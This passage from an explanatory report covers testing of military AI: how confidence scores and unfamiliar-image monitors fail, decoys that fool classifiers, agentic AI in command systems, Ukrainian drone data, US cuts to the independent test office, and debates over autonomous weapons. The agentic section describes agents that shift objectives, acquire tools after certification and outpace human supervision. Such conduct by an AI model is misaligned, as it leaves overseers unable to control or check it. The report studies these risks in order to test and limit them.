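The network's own confidence is an unreliable guide. Suppose a network can answer only "tank", "truck" or "car", and a tractor appears. The network calculates a score for each label, say 8, 3 and 1. A standard formula, called softmax, converts the scores into percentages:

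confidence in "tank" = e^8/(e^8 + e^3 + e^1) = 99%.

The percentages for the three labels must add up to 100 even though none of the labels is right, so 99% means only that "tank" scored much higher than the other two.

A better monitor uses an earlier stage of the calculation, where the network has reduced the image to perhaps a few hundred numbers. Engineers record these numbers for the training images and measure how far a new image's numbers are from the usual pattern. They set the alarm threshold using images of familiar kinds that the network did not train on.

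The following invented example uses a distance score that averages 0 for familiar images, 1 for light haze and 4 for heavy snow, always with a standard deviation of 1:

| False alarms on familiar images | Haze detected | Snow detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 95% |
| 5% | 26% | 99% |

A claim that a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar images therefore means little unless its developers also state which images they used. Even a small change, such as light haze, may cause errors. As with gearbox faults, the rarer unfamiliar images are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If 1 image in 100 shows snow and the threshold lets the monitor wrongly flag 1% of familiar images, about half of all alarms will be false. It is then reasonable to ask a person to look at the image, but abandoning the mission at every alarm would make the drone almost useless.

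The most dangerous errors may raise no alarm. For example, a farmer's tractor with a long boom, half hidden behind a wall, could have an outline so similar to the tanks in the training data that the network labels it "tank" with 99% confidence and the monitor does not flag it. GE Aviation's software had a similar limitation when it analysed data from the helicopter G-REDL, whose failing gear fitted the fleet's normal pattern.

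An enemy can cause such errors deliberately by building decoys or making small changes like those that defeated the road sign networks. A second sensor, such as an infrared camera, may help by showing that the "tank" has a cold engine, but a real tank parked overnight also has one. A warning from the monitor can therefore be a reason to distrust a label, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the label is correct.

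### Language-model agents in command systems

Language models raise further problems when they work as agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, use other software and retain information between tasks. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing, although its 2024 test manual had excluded generative AI until suitable procedures matured.

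Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices that agents weaken:

| Assumption | Why it is weaker for an agent |
|---|---|
| Testers can define the range of behaviour | The agent chooses its own sequence of steps |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent selects its own sources |
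| Connections to other systems are fixed | It can gain tools or additional agents after certification |
| Behaviour is repeatable | A small variation in one step affects all later ones |
| Evidence stays current | The agent's memory changes without a software update |
| The objective stays the same | It may shift under operational pressure |
| Parts that work separately also work together | Agents may give answers that are valid alone but conflict |
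| A person can supervise the system | The operator has less time to intervene and understands less of what is happening |

Testing steps one by one can be misleading. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will correctly complete a task that needs 20 correct steps only about 82% of the time. Two agents can also each make a sensible plan that relies on the same tanker aircraft, and testing each plan separately would not reveal the conflict.

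Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about such systems, but that narrower claims are possible as the methods mature. One such claim is that the agent stays within a defined mission, such as scheduling supply flights between listed bases. Testers would judge the whole sequence of steps, including which sources the agent consulted, as well as its final answer. Separate software could block any plan that leaves an aircraft short of fuel.

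Testers can also measure how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs. If they run the same scenario 100 times and the agent never breaks a given rule, they can be 95% confident that it would break it in fewer than about 3% of runs of that scenario. They should repeat the runs using the memory the agent has built up over weeks of use, since a fresh copy may behave differently.

Under the proposal, approval for use would be a continuing decision. Evidence would expire under conditions set in advance, and a named person or office would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. This is a sensible response to a system that changes in service, but it depends on someone being willing to withdraw an agent that commanders rely on. Richard and colleagues also leave how to assess human supervision to future research. This is a serious gap, because giving a commander the final decision offers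 little protection if the commander cannot judge the options in time.

### Verifying again after every update

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between military hardware, which takes a decade or more to buy, and AI models, which may need updates within hours. It proposes continuous assurance, in which engineers renew the evidence as the software changes, and incremental certification, which would avoid restarting the process after each update. The approach is still largely a plan, with demonstrations of incremental certification scheduled for 2027–2029 and trials under realistic military conditions for 2029–2030.

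Some evidence is already easy to renew, because a computer can check the same properties again for each new version. Under the 2026 contest's time limit, checking all 186 ACAS Xu problems would take at most six hours, which would fit into the overnight updates used for the X-62A. This works for small networks when engineers can write the requirements as formulas.

For other learned components, testers can score recorded behaviour against timed rules without examining the software's inner workings. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) tried this on a racing game and a small mobile robot. Each run's score for a rule is the margin by which it met or broke that rule. If the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from obstacles, a run whose closest approach is 3 metres scores +1, and one whose closest approach is 1.5 metres scores −0.5. The researchers used the scores to decide how to retrain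 the software.

Retraining increased compliance with the six rules by an average of 43.8% and improved the total margin for all of them, but the worst violation became less severe for only three. An average alone could therefore have hidden the lack of improvement in the worst violations of the other three. Sakano and colleagues do not address how to choose scenarios or find rare failures, so a good score applies only to the kinds of run they sampled.

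Reusing a set of test images also makes the results less reliable, even if developers never see the images. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If their scores vary independently, the best will typically score almost 92% by luck, and the team will report an improvement that does not exist. It needs fresh images to measure the chosen version's accuracy fairly.

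Vehicles in service can supply those images. Testers can start with the ones that a monitor flagged as unfamiliar, but they also need a random sample of images that raised no alarm, because the flagged ones leave out the confident errors that the monitor missed. Someone has to find out what each image in the random sample showed.

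## Faster fielding and the dispute over independent testing, 2022 to December 2026

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian forces have sent drones to the front early in their development, lost them in large numbers and used combat reports to decide what to change. Ukraine's government put production in 2024 at more than two million drones, far more than are flown at any test range. The war has therefore produced a great deal of evidence about how drones perform against an enemy who fights back, and it has strengthened the American case for fielding weapons faster. Critics respond that speed makes independent testing more necessary, and they object to the Pentagon's cuts to its test office since 2025.

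### How drones changed in Ukraine

Changes to Ukrainian drones often begin when a unit reports that its drones keep losing their radio link to jamming in a particular area. Engineers move the radio to another frequency, or write software that keeps the drone flying at its target after the link drops. The new version reaches the front within days or weeks, and the Russians then adjust their jammers. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect.

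Ukraine lost about 90% of the drones it used in the first months of the war, according to figures published in November 2022 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British research institute. A quadcopter lasted about three flights on average and a fixed-wing drone about six, and only about a third of missions succeeded.

If a third of flights end in a loss, a quadcopter has a 1.7% chance of surviving ten of them, so there is little point in paying for a motor that lasts 1,000 hours or a HUMS that tracks its wear. Assembly faults matter more, because almost every drone is nearly new when it flies. Measuring the current in each motor before launch would catch some of these faults.

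Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target by video, failed to reach it. Even so, drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. At a failure rate of 70%, one hit takes 3.3 launches on average, or about $1,700 if each drone costs $500. The failures include drones that the enemy jammed or shot down, so the failure rate does not measure reliability in the engineering sense.

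The result also depends on which missions count. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, wrote in 2025 that 43% of the unit's launches hit the intended target. The share fell to between 20% and 30% when Jajcay included missions the unit had declined because of weather, interference or technical problems.

Software that takes over in the last part of a drone's flight may raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to a 2025 estimate by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute. The drone no longer needs a radio link at the end, when jamming is often worst, but without one there may be nobody watching when it strikes.

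### What combat records leave out

Investigators can often examine the broken part after a helicopter crash. But small drones lost behind enemy lines are rarely recovered, so their makers have only the video and data the drones sent before they were lost. A jammed radio, a dead battery and a crashed flight computer can all end the video in the same way.

Suppose a unit launches 1,000 drones and films 300 hits. In another 250 cases the video shows what went wrong, and 50 of those are equipment faults. In the remaining 450 the video stops without showing the cause. Equipment faults therefore account for between 5% of launches (50 drones), if they caused none of the 450 unexplained losses, and 50% (500 drones), if they caused all of them. Engineers who assume that jamming caused most of the unexplained losses may redesign the radio when the fault was in the battery connector.

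Engineers can narrow down why a drone's signal was lost if the drone sends a few health readings along with its video. If the battery voltage collapses two seconds before the signal ends, jamming is an unlikely cause. If the readings stay normal until the signal ends, engineers still cannot tell jamming from a direct hit or a sudden computer fault.

Combat data are better for comparing versions. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 30% to 40%, a unit needs about 360 launches of each version. That many launches against realistic jamming would be hard to carry out on a test range, but they can happen within weeks on a busy front. The comparison is fair only if the unit flies both versions in the same places and on the same days. If it saves the new version for its best pilots, that version will look better than it is.

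Attacks on the wrong target are the hardest failures to count. Ukraine rewards units for filmed hits with points they can exchange for equipment, so units have much more reason to document successes than mistakes. A film of a burning truck may not show who was inside, and if a drone picks its own target after losing its link, there may be no film of the attack.

### The case for speed

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, argued for speed in a speech in November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Military Times (2026). Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase turns out badly, and operational risk is the chance that troops fight without what they need. He also called speed of delivery the department's "organizing principle".

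The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 applies this thinking to software, arguing that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the strategy puts the department on a wartime footing, calls for an "AI first" force and sets new timelines for development.

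Support for faster fielding extends beyond the Pentagon. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes delays in buying new technology and applying lessons from modern battlefields. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the national counter-drone task force who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

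Testing an update can use up most of the time in which it would help. Suppose an update would raise a drone's hit rate from 30% to 40%, an army launches 1,000 drones a week, and the enemy will replace its jammers in eight weeks, ending the gain. Fielding the update at once would give 800 extra hits, but fielding it after six weeks of tests would give only 200.

But the same figures also support a short test. Two days of trials would mean about 29 fewer hits, but would reveal a serious fault before it reached thousands of drones. If the update cut the hit rate to 20%, fielding it untested would mean 100 fewer hits in the first week alone. Hegseth's distinction is also less clear here, because a fault that nobody finds before delivery becomes an operational risk.

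Better-organised testing can save time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with the practice of leading companies, which involve testers early and test repeatedly as the design changes. The Pentagon's policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most spending on new weapons largely omitted these practices. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five, but all 13 were still open in March 2026.

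### Why a cheaper drone can be the better buy

An army that can replace its losses may do better with a cheaper drone than a more reliable one. Suppose one model costs $30,000 and works 80% of the time, while another costs $40,000 and works 95% of the time. The last row of the table also assumes that the cheaper model attacks the wrong target on 1% of launches and the other on 0.1%.

| | $30,000 drone | $40,000 drone |
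|---|---|---|
| Drones per $1 million | 33.3 | 25 |
| Successes per $1 million | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| Wrong-target attacks per 1,000 successes | 12.5 | 1.1 |

By cost per success, the cheap model wins. The more reliable one would be worth buying only if its price fell below $35,625.

The ranking can change once the buyer counts more than the drone's price. Each launch also takes up a crew, transport and a chance to attack, and may reveal the crew's position. If these add more than about $23,300 to the cost of each launch, the $40,000 drone is the better buy. For a crew under fire that gets one shot at a tank, they may add far more than the price of the drone.

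Sending more drones makes up for independent failures but not for shared ones. If two of the cheap drones fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%. If a jammer stops both at once, the second adds nothing, just as a second computer with the same software error as the first gives little protection.

The argument applies to drones that fail to work, but not to drones that attack the wrong target. A buyer can replace a dud for the price of another drone, but no replacement can undo the harm done by a drone that hits an ambulance. If each drone has a 1% chance of making such an attack, sending two raises the chance to about 2%. The argument therefore suits a drone whose pilot confirms the target, or one flying where there is nothing else to hit. A buyer of drones that choose their own targets needs a separate limit on wrong attacks, however cheap each drone is.

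### The drone boat collisions of 2025

Accidents with uncrewed boats have shown that a malfunction can endanger others. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a boat built by Saronic had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. A boat from a rival, BlackSea Technologies, hit its side, rode up over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, whose captain was thrown into the water and rescued.

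A person familiar with both accidents told Reuters that they resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon suspended a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers.

Careful testing of each part can miss faults of this kind. For example, autonomy software might send a throttle setting twice a second to a boat that keeps its last setting until a new one arrives. Each meets its own specification, but if the connection fails while the throttle is fully open, the boat continues at full speed. Engineers could find the problem in harbour by cutting the connection at each throttle setting, but only if someone is responsible for testing the two products together.

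Making the boat stop when messages stop is an obvious remedy, though it can create a new hazard. The Wall Street Journal reported that in a May 2025 exercise more than a dozen drone boats rejected commands and idled, as their fail-safe required, which left them adrift as a hazard to other vessels. Other boats therefore have to detect a stationary boat and steer around it, which the BlackSea boat in the July collision failed to do.

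Supporters of fast development can fairly say that tests are meant to expose such faults, and that these tests did so before a war. There has also been progress since then. In June 2026 Defense One reported that a Navy drone boat had rescued a helicopter crew downed at sea, apparently the first such rescue. The rescue and the collisions don't show how often such boats fail, because nobody has published how many hours they ran.

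### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after a series of weapons failed. The armed services still run most tests, but the office approves the test plans, checks the results and reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether a weapon works in realistic conditions. It is independent of the people who buy the weapons, so it has less reason to overlook a fault that would delay a purchase.

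On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, and to end its contractor support. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that he cited a review, which had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that he expected to save $300 million a year. That is about one dollar in every 3,800 of the proposed 2027 defence budget, which Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) puts at $1.141 trillion.

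The office has since regained some posts and had 45 by January 2026. The figures below, from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), cover its main areas of work.

| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

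The number of cyber posts has almost recovered, but the air, naval and land areas, which would normally cover most uncrewed vehicles, have 19 posts in total instead of 48.

GAO published these findings on 30 June 2026. Staff told GAO that they now covered more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to central test data for about two months when the contractor's work stopped. Military Times points out that GAO found a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon getting through testing. This is weak reassurance because the office now has fewer people to find such a case.

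Much of the growth in buying is in programs the office does not oversee. The Pentagon uses a route called the middle tier of acquisition to develop and field weapons faster, with fewer steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on this route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more. Staff feared that the services might use the route to avoid operational tests.

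GAO's October report found related problems in the office that leads the Pentagon's AI work. The office sets policy on responsible AI, but it lacks some of the staff it needs and has not clearly defined roles in the forum where officials settle problems. In August 2025 the Pentagon also moved the office down a level, so it no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary. GAO counted 378 reported uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. It recommended clearer roles and action on staffing, arguing that troops adopt AI faster when they have reason to trust it.

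By 31 July 2026 the test office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website, according to a letter to Hegseth released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In the letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked what analysis supported the removal and cited a law that requires an unclassified version of the report for Congress. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a way to save money.

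Some test findings would help an enemy, so there is a case for withholding details. But withholding everything also harms the services. During the 2010s, published test reports repeatedly described false alarms in the F-35's health monitoring, warning the designers of later systems about the problem.

### How many programmes the office oversees

Published counts of the office's work differ, mainly because they include different programmes. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counted programmes that the office had marked for operational testing. GAO counted the whole oversight list, which also includes programmes marked only for live-fire tests of how well a weapon destroys its target or survives an attack.

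| Count | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing only (POGO) | 251 in May 2025 | 152 in August 2025 |
| Whole oversight list (GAO) | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that the Army's new XM7 rifle was no longer marked for operational testing but stayed on the list for live-fire tests. The rifle would therefore be among the 173 programmes but not the 152. Such cases probably explain most of the difference of 21. Breaking Defense presents 173 as the number before the cuts, which conflicts with GAO's table.

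The whole list shrank by 92 programmes, or 35%. Some left for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation, a merger or the end of testing, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. A programme that leaves the list loses the independent check, though its own service may still test it. The remaining programmes also get less attention, because the office had nearly four programmes for every authorised civilian post in January 2026, up from about two before the cuts.

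### The case for prohibition

Some critics doubt that any test office could do enough. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest. Human Rights Watch and many governments have also called for a treaty.

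The ICRC bases its argument on the law of war, which requires commanders to judge before an attack whether it will distinguish fighters from civilians and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. They can do that only if they can foresee roughly what the weapon will hit, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know the exact target, place or time. Tests could provide that foresight if they resembled the coming battle, but this is difficult because people move about and the enemy tries to deceive the sensors. The ICRC concludes that if the commander still cannot foresee the effects after testing, using the weapon is unlawful or close to it.

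The United States has long replied that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and that a new ban might rule out weapons more accurate than a frightened soldier. People also misidentify targets, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. The argument is serious, because banning a weapon that makes fewer mistakes would lead to more deaths. But the argument depends on an error rate measured in the conditions of use. Showing that the rate is low takes thousands of representative trials, and the enemy can make those trials unrepresentative by changing its camouflage.

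Another reply is that commanders can make a weapon more predictable by restricting how it is used. Suppose there is one civilian truck for every 10 square kilometres, and the weapon mistakes one such truck in 1,000 for a military one. If it searches 500 square kilometres, it will encounter about 50 trucks and have about a 5% chance of attacking at least one by mistake. With the same software, the chance falls to about 0.05% if it searches only 5 square kilometres. The ICRC itself wants limits on area, duration and targets for weapons that remain legal.

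Restrictions work well at sea or in an empty desert, where there are few civilians to mistake for a target. They work less well in a town, and they do not show whether the error rate is one in 1,000 or one in 50. The two sides therefore disagree less about a ship's defensive gun than one would expect from their slogans. They still disagree sharply about a drone that hunts vehicles among civilians, where much depends on whether anyone can measure the error rate.

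Opponents of a ban also doubt that anyone could enforce it. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one overnight. This makes cheating easier, but it is not evidence that unpredictable weapons are acceptable. Governments might still want a rule for their own forces even if they could not detect every violation.

### US policy in December 2026

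President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite Directive 3000.09, which sets the testing requirements for autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports the order and still gives January 2023 as the directive's last update. The rewrite could tighten or loosen the rules. Earlier in the year, Hegseth had told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The department took coercive action against Anthropic when the company refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

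The Pentagon can change a directive on its own, but only Congress can change a law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee therefore wrote much of the existing review process into its draft of the annual defence bill. Its text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

The Coons–Reed bill would require the test office to ensure that every covered weapon works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, however the Pentagon buys it. This would close the gap left by the middle tier. But according to Liang, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might have too few staff to do this work.

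The bill's wording also has weaknesses. Approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant", although retraining a classifier can change what a weapon attacks without changing anything else about it. The bill does call for suitable tests after changes. But it exempts supervised defensive weapons from its testing requirement, whereas the directive exempts them only from senior review. If the directive's testing requirement disappeared, probably neither document would require testing for a crew-supervised Patriot battery.

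The committee's draft would also set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they are more common, which makes a change in their rate easier to detect. Suppose a fleet averages two wrong attacks and 100 near misses a year, and both rates rise by half. Even at the old rate, about a third of years would have three or more wrong attacks, so one such year would be weak evidence of a change. A jump from 100 near misses to 150 would almost never happen by chance. Analysts would also need to know how many missions the fleet flew, and units would have to report mistakes that could embarrass them.

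The repository was still a proposal on 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the defence bill. The House released its own version the same day, and Aviation Week reports that differences remain. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, and another on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. It also provides for a different "test and evaluation repository", which the House Armed Services Committee describes in an earlier version as a central list of test facilities.

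The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that will use these weapons. According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), in July Hegseth created the post of manager for uncrewed systems, who reports directly to the top of the department. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 30 September he announced the command to bring together the services' scattered drone efforts.

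The command is not yet a working headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for nominating a commander by 7 January 2027 and reaching initial capability by 1 October. A new command of this type needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress passes no law. The command's stated mission includes "winning the cost exchange", the same measure by which the $30,000 drone beats the $40,000 one.
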